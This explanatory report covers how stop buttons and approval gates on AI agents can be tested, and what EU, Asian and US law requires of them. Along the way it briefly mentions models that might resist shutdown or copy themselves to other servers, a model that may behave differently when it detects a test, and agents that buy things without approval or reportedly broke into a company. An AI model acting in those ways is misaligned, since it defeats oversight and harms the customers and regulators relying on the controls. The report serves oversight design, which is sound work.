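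Website auditors mostly avoid the problem because they don't need the site owner's cooperation, but they get less access, as the private advertising contracts show. The travel agent can be tested both ways, with one evaluator working from the company's logs and another using bought accounts to check whether the main findings hold. If the first reports no purchases without a prompt and the second finds several in a week, the customer has good reason to distrust the first report.

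### What to put in the report, and what to check afterwards

"Independently tested stop button" is too vague to be useful to a buyer. A useful summary for the travel agent might read:

> This result covers the stop button in Android app 4.2, with harness build 1187, the model version of 2 November 2026 and standard settings. From 3 to 9 November, evaluators pressed the button once at a random time in each of 299 different bookings. One stop was late (41 seconds), during a card payment. No runs were excluded. The result is void after any change to the model, the harness or the payment tools.

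With this information, a buyer can check whether the product on offer is the one that passed and see that the only failure happened during a payment. The full report should list what access the evaluator had, who paid for the evaluation, and whether the company could change the text before publication.

Even a good test will probably miss rare faults. If one stop in a thousand fails, a test of 299 presses has only about a 26% chance of finding the fault. At 10,000 presses a month, the travel company would find about ten such failures by checking its live records. Live records also avoid the risk that the model detects a test and behaves differently.

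The travel company could automatically compare every card charge with its record of approvals and raise an alarm if a charge has no matching Allow. For each real press of Stop, it could record the time of the agent's last outside request. Evaluators could then inspect a random sample of these records, with customers' personal details removed, and compare the results with those of the pre-release test.

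Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more active monitoring, in which software watches an agent at work and either halts it or calls a person when something looks wrong. It recommends basing the amount of monitoring on the stakes, how easily someone can reverse an action, and what the agent can do. By that standard, a hotel payment deserves much closer monitoring than a search for flights.

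Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures. The monitor also needs testing, which an evaluator can do by sending an unapproved payment through the test bank and checking that the alarm goes off. Comparing charges with approvals reveals a missing prompt only after the money has moved, so the company still needs to test the approval gate before customers use it.

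## What do the EU AI Act and laws in Asia require?

The EU's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to test them before sale and give people a way to stop them. These rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most of the companies will assess their own products. The AI travel agent probably falls outside the rules. Officials in South Korea, Vietnam and China can order a stop in some circumstances, but the stop provisions in those countries' AI laws don't require anyone to prove beforehand that the stop would work.

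### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its intended use may fall into one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or policing. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk.

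Booking holidays isn't one of the eight areas, so suppose the travel company also sells a hiring agent that reads job applications, sends rejections and books interviews. Under the Act, the company is the provider because it puts the agent on the market, and an employer that uses the agent is a deployer.

A provider can claim that its product poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It must record its reasons before selling the product, and authorities can ask to see them. The hiring agent couldn't qualify for this exemption, which excludes systems that profile people.

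The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Some products will have longer to comply. If the company lawfully sells one copy of the hiring agent before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. This could exempt a machine for years. An agent's developer may replace the underlying AI model within months, but it's unclear whether that would count as a significant change.

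The amendments exempt factory machines from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission, the EU's executive, must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, with those requirements applying by August 2028.

### What the provider must build

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

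Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. If a recruiter stops the hiring agent halfway through a batch of applications, one evaluator might take a safe state to mean that no more rejections go out and that applicants who already have an interview time keep it. Another might also expect the agent to withdraw the rejections it has just sent. The Act sets no deadline for the halt and doesn't specify which effects may remain afterward, so the provider has to supply most of the details needed to test the requirement.

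The provider can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, the hiring agent's instructions might tell the employer's IT department to lock the agent's email account after a stop. An evaluator would then have to test that procedure at the employer, because pressing the stop button in the provider's laboratory would check only part of the control.

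The Act doesn't generally require a high-risk system to get human approval before it acts. One exception covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve the hiring agent's rejections, but EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people.

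### Testing and paperwork

Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to requiring proof that a stop works. A provider must test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include the stop, so a provider that had never tested its stop would find it hard to claim compliance.

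The Act lets the provider choose the test thresholds. By the formula for stop tests, a provider that sets a limit of 1% late stops needs 299 button presses with no late stop to support it, but a limit of 10% needs only 29. The Act requires thresholds appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so an authority could object that 10% is too lax for an agent that rejects job applicants. But it would probably do so only after the product was on sale.

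The EU AI Act is even vaguer about whether oversight works in practice. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. People approved many bad requests in experiments, so a test that plants errors to see whether overseers catch them would be good evidence of this awareness, but the Act doesn't require one.

The provider must also put together a technical file under Annex IV. The file must contain an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, a description of the testing procedures and metrics, and test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The recent amendments simplify documentation for smaller firms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

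Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for the deployer. Perez considers these documentation duties limited, because they apply before deployment and the only technical measure they include is help with interpreting the system's output. That is true, but an authority could still use the signed test reports to check the number of presses and the excluded runs against the company's claims, and to ask why nobody pressed Stop while an email was going out. The employer is entitled only to the instructions, so it should ask for the test results in the contract if it wants them.

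### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider does this alone for most uses in Annex III, including hiring. A biometric system may need assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, particularly if the provider hasn't followed the relevant standards. For a regulated product such as a medical device, who does the assessment depends on the law for that product. The European Union's amending regulation clarifies that putting high-risk AI into a product doesn't automatically require an outside assessment if the product's own rules let the manufacturer rely on standards instead.

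The hiring agent could therefore reach employers before anyone outside the company has pressed its Stop button. The company may assess itself honestly, but it chooses the thresholds and test cases and signs the result.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which matters for an agent whose model, tools and harness change often. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents badly because it assumes that systems have clear boundaries when they go on sale and that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards. A weekly update that breaks the Stop button might look too small to count as a substantial modification, so the provider could complete every required assessment and still miss the fault.

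A harmonised standard could fill many of these gaps. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers that follow it meet the requirements it covers. European standards bodies have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Standards for the high-risk rules were still late in July 2026, when lawmakers postponed those rules.

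The finished standard may not contain a stopping time or a minimum number of tests. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. In the meantime, providers can consult national advice, although following it doesn't create the same presumption. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* devoted to Article 14.

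### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the employer must follow the hiring agent's instructions for use and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. The employer must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months if it controls them. An evaluator could use those logs to check how quickly real stops took effect, if the agent records the right events.

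The employer must also monitor the hiring agent. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the authority. Perez objects that the Act gives deployers no independent way to discover such a risk. The provider writes the instructions and knows far more about the system.

Nobody in this chain has to confirm that the system has stopped. Suppose the recruiter presses Stop, the screen changes to "Stopped", and the employer promptly informs the company and the authority. They may all have complied with the law even if a helper agent is still sending rejections.

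Responsibility can also move to a firm that has less control over the agent. The employer takes on the provider's duties if it sells the hiring agent under its own name, modifies it substantially, or uses an agent intended for general office work to screen applicants. The original developer must then give the employer information and reasonable technical access, unless the developer had ruled out high-risk uses. Perez notes that the Act ties this help mainly to conformity assessment and doesn't mention stopping a running system.

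### What authorities can demand

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale. They can demand a provider's documents and carry out inspections. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, they can also acquire products under a cover identity, which would let them test the version that customers get.

Authorities can read the source code only as a last resort. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, an authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Testing first makes sense for a stop button, since pressing it is usually quicker than reading the code. It works less well for a fault that appears only during a server outage, because every test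 might pass, and the authority would then have little reason to ask for the code.

*Article 77* also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. They can do this if the documents aren't enough to tell whether the system has broken the law on fundamental rights. An equality agency might ask for testing if the hiring agent kept rejecting older applicants after recruiters had stopped it.

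An authority that finds a system both risky and non-compliant must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally in no more than 15 working days. It can also order changes to a compliant system that still presents a risk. If the technical file is missing and the company doesn't produce it, the authority can restrict or ban the system. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but the authority has no power to press the Stop button itself.

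Which authority supervises an AI system depends on whether the company that built it also made the underlying model. The 2026 amendments give the European AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent would come under the AI Office, but a hiring agent built on another company's model would usually come under a national authority. An employer that used OpenAI's agent would still come under a national authority. If that authority wanted action against OpenAI, it could ask the AI Office, which would have up to four months to say whether it would use its powers.

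Outside evaluators can send their findings to an authority as a complaint. The authority has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to investigate.

### Powers over the model underneath

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, the large models that many products run on. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026, long before the stop-button rule applies. It can test a model, with the help of independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

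These powers are much broader and less precise than a stop button. If the Commission withdrew the model inside the hiring agent, every product using that model in the EU could lose it, so withdrawal would be a poor remedy for a harness that fails to cancel an email.

Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The dangers it covers include people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers that sign it agree to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks aren't acceptable, but they make that judgment themselves.

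The Code also expects providers to have independent outside evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Such an evaluation might examine whether a model resists being shut down, as Schlatter and colleagues did, but it wouldn't normally show whether the Stop button in a finished product works.

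### What remains for the travel agent

If the travel agent isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require the company to give it a stop button, test its approval prompts or keep a technical file. The company must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI where that isn't obvious, and support its staff in learning about AI. Authorities can act against any AI system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, but paying €240 for the wrong hotel is mainly a financial loss.

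Other EU laws may be more useful. Consumer law prohibits misleading advertising, so a company that promises its agent will ask before every purchase could be breaking the law if the agent doesn't. An evaluator's bank log would be good evidence in such a case.

EU payment law goes further by requiring a kind of approval gate outside the agent's harness. For many online payments, the customer's bank must check that the customer is the one paying and tie that check to a specific amount and recipient. If a traveller approves a €240 payment to one hotel, the agent shouldn't be able to use that approval to pay €290 to another. Some small payments and payments to trusted recipients are exempt, and a company may be able to charge a saved card without a new check. The rule also doesn't help the traveller stop an agent that is sending emails or cancelling reservations.

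### Seven laws out of forty

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven. To count, a law had to let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require the system to include a way to halt it. Three of the seven apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU AI Act, an older South Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four apply to a service, a type of content or a customer's licence.

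The 40 entries include 13 similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has a stop requirement. Counting those laws as one would raise the share from 17.5% to 25%, or seven out of 28. Several other entries, such as companies' own safety policies, couldn't impose a legal duty. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, so the survey doesn't cover every machine that uses AI.

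None of the 40 laws in the survey specifies the order in which to shut down an agent's parts. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the harness, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. A different company may control each one. None of the laws provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once, even though cutting off the travel agent's model would not stop a payment its harness had already sent.

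### South Korea, Vietnam and China

The older South Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" if that is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt the protective measures that include this shutdown, so an official could request one that the company had never built.

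South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign people to manage and oversee their systems, and to keep documents verifying their safety measures. If an investigation finds a breach, the minister can order the company to end it. The law doesn't explicitly require that systems can be shut down, but it allows funding for research into how emergency shutdown could work.

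Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall when necessary. During a transition period, they can halt older systems that they judge to pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

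Perez lists two Chinese laws. The more recent one, in force since July 2026, covers services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Another article requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. Perez doesn't count that duty, because the service keeps running for everyone else. It is still one of the most relevant rules in the survey for evaluating user controls, because the user decides when to stop. But it applies to conversation, so it probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that only books hotels.

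| Law | Who can stop the system or order a stop | When | Proof in advance that the stop works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The assigned overseer; the deployer must suspend use | When the overseer chooses; when the deployer sees a risk | The provider's own tests, from December 2027 |
| South Korea, informatization law | Any central agency head, by request | Imminent harm to life or body | Not required |
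| South Korea, AI law | The science minister | After an investigation finds a breach | Not required |
| Vietnam, AI law | Developers, providers and authorities | A serious incident, or serious risk from an older system | Not required |
| China, human-like AI services | The provider, the regulator or the user | A major threat, a breach or a request to leave | Not required |

The last column covers only the stop provisions that Perez reproduces. Other parts of these laws, or regulations made under them, could lead to tests. A Vietnamese official investigating an incident might well ask whether anyone had tried the suspension procedure. But the provisions in the table don't require any company to answer that question before an incident.

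### How often does anything stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied what happened in real cases, using 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each incident. Perez settled some of their disagreements personally and the rest by fixed rules. The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. The other 1,213 divide as follows:

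| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but the legal authority or institution was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a built-in switch. In the rest, a company withdrew its product, an agency or court ordered a halt, or a platform or cloud provider cut the system off.

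Perez concludes that, for most kinds of harm, stopping harmful AI is more a legal problem than a technical one. That conclusion depends heavily on one coding rule, which required the models to classify harms from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as missing a legal power. When Perez counted the 78 disputed cases settled by this rule as technical instead, the legal share of the missing stops fell from 80% to 68%. But both models also cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical would lower the share to about 41%.

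The classifications are uncertain for other reasons too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five. The database collects things that went wrong, so a user who quietly stops an agent in time is unlikely to appear in it. The 80% of incidents without a stop is therefore not an estimate of how often stop buttons fail.

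For agents, the pattern was reversed. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but missing, the gap was technical. This suggests that a legal power to halt an agent may be of little use unless someone has built a working stop. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to show what is usually missing when an agent like the travel agent does harm.

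## What can American regulators require?

American regulators can already act against a company whose stop button or approval prompt doesn't work as advertised. They mostly rely on consumer laws much older than AI agents, and they usually act after customers have complained. California may require some testing, but its plans concern a developer's ability to shut down a whole model, which wouldn't help a user stop an agent from booking a hotel.

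### False promises about a control

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a company deceives customers if it says or leaves out something likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

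Suppose the travel agent is sold in the United States and asks for approval before only 95% of purchases. The company's promise to ask before every purchase is then false. Reasonable customers would take that promise literally, and it would matter to anyone deciding whether to save a card in the app. A vaguer promise about the stop button would be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to show what customers reasonably expected the button to stop.

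States have similar laws. In November 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over its location settings. Google had told users on a help page that if they turned off a setting called Location History, it would no longer store the places they went. But a second setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and also collected locations. The Associated Press exposed the practice in 2018, after Princeton researchers had confirmed its findings. Google said it had already changed the policies at issue. Under the settlement, it has to show users more information when they switch a location setting on or off.

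The travel agent could mislead customers in the same way if its Stop button halted the booking but a separate fare alert could still buy tickets.

A control can also work only in part. In 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping written transcripts of what children had said to Alexa, its voice assistant, even after parents had asked the company to delete the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty under a children's privacy law. An evaluator who checked only whether the recordings had been deleted would have missed any remaining transcripts.

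Outside testers can prompt such cases. In 2012, the Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer reported that Google was placing tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser, although Google had told Safari users that the browser's default settings would opt them out. The FTC said that this violated an earlier order against Google, which paid $22.5 million without admitting a violation. An evaluator's log from a mock bank could similarly support a case against a company whose agent pays without asking.

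### Evidence before the claim

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing it. A promise about payments therefore requires more evidence than a promise to find cheap flights. This rule is the closest that general federal consumer law comes to a duty to test a stop button, though it doesn't specify how many tests are needed or who must run them.

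The FTC has applied the rule to AI products. In 2025, it alleged that Workado had advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. In a 2024 case against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, the FTC objected that the company hadn't tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that advertises a stop button it has never tested would have a similar problem.

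A company can reduce its risk under deception law by promising less. A claim such as "designed to keep you in control" is so vague that no test could disprove it. The law may therefore encourage vague documentation, which evaluators find hardest to use, although the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression as well as its literal wording.

### Purchases nobody approved

The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company has promised nothing. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Small losses can count as substantial if enough people suffer them.

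The FTC's 2014 case against Apple is a useful precedent for approval gates. After a parent entered a password to approve one purchase in a child's game, the child could buy more for 15 minutes without the password. According to the FTC, Apple didn't tell parents this. One woman complained that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*.

In the settlement, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, to get express, informed consent before charging for in-app purchases, and to let customers withdraw consent to future charges at any time. Applied to the travel agent, the consent terms would amount to an approval gate and an "always allow" button that the customer can switch off. They bind only Apple, but the legal theory succeeded in federal court in 2016, when Amazon fought a similar case and lost.

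Joshua Wright, one of the FTC's four commissioners at the time, voted against the Apple settlement. He argued that the window was convenient for a great many users and had harmed only a tiny share. An AI company could say the same about an agent that skips some prompts, especially since people approve nearly all the prompts they see. The argument would be more persuasive if the company had measured its needless prompt rate and the losses from purchases that went through without a prompt.

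### What an order can impose

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to win refunds in court. A typical case ends in an order that lasts 20 years, with fines if the company breaks it.

Such an order can include outside checks. In 2014, Snapchat settled charges that its supposedly disappearing messages could be saved, and agreed to have an independent professional monitor its privacy programme for 20 years. Under Facebook's stricter 2019 order, an outside assessor reports every two years and has to rely on its own sampling and testing, not mainly on what Facebook's managers tell it. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. A similar order against the travel company could require an assessor to test the Stop button during real bookings for 20 years.

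An earlier order also required outside assessments of Facebook. PricewaterhouseCoopers concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An outside assessment is therefore of little use unless the assessor examines where a control is likely to fail.

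State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 purchases made without the promised prompt could in principle cost the travel company $1 million. A court would decide how to count the violations.

These precedents concern purchases, privacy settings and advertising, so applying them to an agent's controls means arguing by analogy. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. That suit is about agents, but it concerns harm to outsiders, not a control that failed a customer. In September, news organisations had reported an FTC inquiry into AI companies, but an inquiry can end without charges and isn't evidence that any company's controls broke the law.

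### California builds a system of auditors

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches specified high-risk situations. This makes the developer's own safety promises binding, much as deception law does for promises to consumers, but the law doesn't require a stop button in every product built on the developer's models.

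In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Both laws could help people check user controls. An AI "system" can include the harness and its buttons, so a certified organisation might test them, and a registered auditor might check whether the travel company's promises comply with state consumer law. But establishing who is qualified to test a button doesn't oblige anyone to have it tested. The state also needs time to set up the framework and registry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of May 1, 2027 for publishing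 the application criteria for verifiers and December 1, 2027 for key work on the registry.

Newsom set those deadlines on September 18 in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order also gave state officials until November 16 to report on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of several new duties for frontier developers. One was a "kill switch" that could shut down a frontier model and that an independent organisation would keep testing. Another was periodic audits by verifiers placed inside the companies' laboratories.

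CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that the 2026 order didn't require any company to install a switch. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of certain powerful models maintain the ability to shut them down promptly. The order went further than the bill's basic idea in one respect, by raising the question of continuing proof that a switch works, since a single demonstration would soon go out of date.

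### What the November report proposes

Newsom released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The California Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models.

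The Al Bayan news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes those procedures in more detail. A developer would work with its cloud providers to plan how to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access to its systems. Independent bodies would periodically test the procedures to check that a model couldn't resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

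This resembles a stop test on a much larger scale. The tester would again have to check what was still running rather than rely on the control panel, but in data centres that several companies may own. The agency acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable. The developer's switch may have no effect on a copy of the model that someone else holds.

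Under a California proposal, the developer would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model, and state officials could order a shutdown if it couldn't or wouldn't. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each shutdown, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

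The agency also recommends ways to keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them. California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. Auditors would give regulators their findings without redactions. On the choice of auditor, the agency recommends only that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that a developer couldn't pick a lenient auditor.

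None of this would help the travel agent's customers much, because the report covers only catastrophic risk. California law defines that as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. At about $250 a room, a single event would have to include four million wrong hotel bookings to reach that sum. People who worked on the recommendations argue that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to evaluate other harms. That seems plausible for the licensing rules and the auditors' rights of access, but testing whether a data centre has shut down a model wouldn't show whether a customer sees a prompt before payment.

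The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which reproduces material from the governor's office, quotes praise from several AI policy groups. Some of these groups already promote outside auditing, so their praise doesn't show how lawmakers or the companies will respond.

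By early December, lawmakers had begun to turn the ideas into bills. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that State Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker a bill to pace AI development. Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another executive order the following week so agencies could prepare before the laws passed. He also wanted a special session, which would let new laws take effect immediately. But the new legislature was due to be sworn in on December 7, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, seemed more likely to decide whether to call one. Becerra had promised "real shutdown authority".

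### Shutting down a model or stopping an agent

Shutting down a whole model can cut off more users than a regulator's order covers. In June 2026, according to Perez, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1.

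The government used export-control powers rather than a law about stopping AI. A business whose agents ran on Fable 5 would have lost those agents even if they were doing nothing wrong. By contrast, a user's stop button can halt one task without disturbing anyone else, but it can't contain a dangerous model that thousands of people are using.

American laws and proposals differ in which of these controls they reach:

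| Text | Control it concerns | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Any control a company offers consumers, including a stop button or approval gate | In force |
| California SB 53 | A developer's own measures against catastrophic risk | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever the verifier or auditor assesses | Signed; the state is still setting up both schemes |
| California's November report | A developer's shutdown of a frontier model | Recommendations |
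| AI Kill Switch Act | A developer's shutdown of its most powerful systems | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A company's internal controls on its models | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Ways to override or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Voluntary |

IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, senators announced a bill with an "emergency button". The effect of either bill would depend heavily on whether anyone had to test the switch, because a duty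 to maintain the ability to halt a system is weaker than a duty to prove that it works.

Security specialists object that a shutdown could disrupt essential services that depend on the model. They also note that when a company builds an agent into a customer's software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer should press the button. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Rebholz recommends that organisations concentrate on the agents they run themselves. Other specialists suggest routing an agent's tool requests through a gateway that monitors them for anomalies, such as a sudden burst of calls or repeated refusals of permission. A business could then cut off one agent at the gateway while the others keep working.

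The White House accord that AI companies signed in September adds an outside auditor but no penalties. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it could still face a deception charge from the FTC, which has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which would be easier for a promise about payments than for one about a laboratory's internal monitoring.

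NIST, the federal standards institute, publishes guidance but doesn't regulate companies. Its 2023 framework calls for organisations to have working mechanisms to deactivate AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms. A customer could write this into a contract, but would have to add a deadline and a test, because the framework includes neither.

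### The dispute over state laws

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that included a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the failed push in Congress for a moratorium.

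An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs Congress to pass a law that overrides the states, or a court to find that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Perez notes that Congress hasn't enacted any federal system for stopping AI, so there is no national shutdown rule for California's proposals to contradict. Newsom also wants stronger federal regulation and has offered California's rules as a baseline.

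The outcome matters less for the travel agent than for a frontier developer. The states' case against Google rested on general consumer law, which applies to a misleading button whether or not AI is involved. A federal law aimed at AI-specific rules might still allow such cases, depending on its wording.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Consumer protection cases are slow. Google settled with the states over its location settings four years after the Associated Press reported on them. These cases also tend to begin after somebody notices a harm, but a stop button can be broken for months before a customer needs it. Buyers can't easily choose the safer product either, because few developers publish test results for these controls.

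Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules. She argues that an AI company shouldn't be left to judge its own risks. The comparison supports independent checks, but unlike a pill, an agent may change the week after it is tested.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Authorities and independent evaluators would have a legal right to see the evidence they need. Perez also wants safeguards in case the stop fails. For the travel agent, the company might have to prove that it can halt the harness and cut off the agent's card access, and have a plan for cancelling any bookings that still go through.

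Small companies could fairly object to the cost. As an invented example, a test hotel and bank might cost $60,000 to build and $2,000 for each weekly test, or $164,000 in the first year. That is about 16 cents per booking for a company with a million bookings, but about $33 per booking for one with 5,000. A shared test environment would reduce the largest part of a small company's initial bill. Lawmakers could also exempt agents that can do little harm.

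Frequent updates make an annual certificate almost useless, but regulators could still require testing. A regulator could require the company to repeat an automated stop test after each relevant update and keep the logs, so that inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the tests. The FTC might be able to write such a rule under its existing powers, and companies that broke it could face fines for a first violation. But Congress has made the procedure for these rules slow, and a court could find that the FTC had exceeded its authority.

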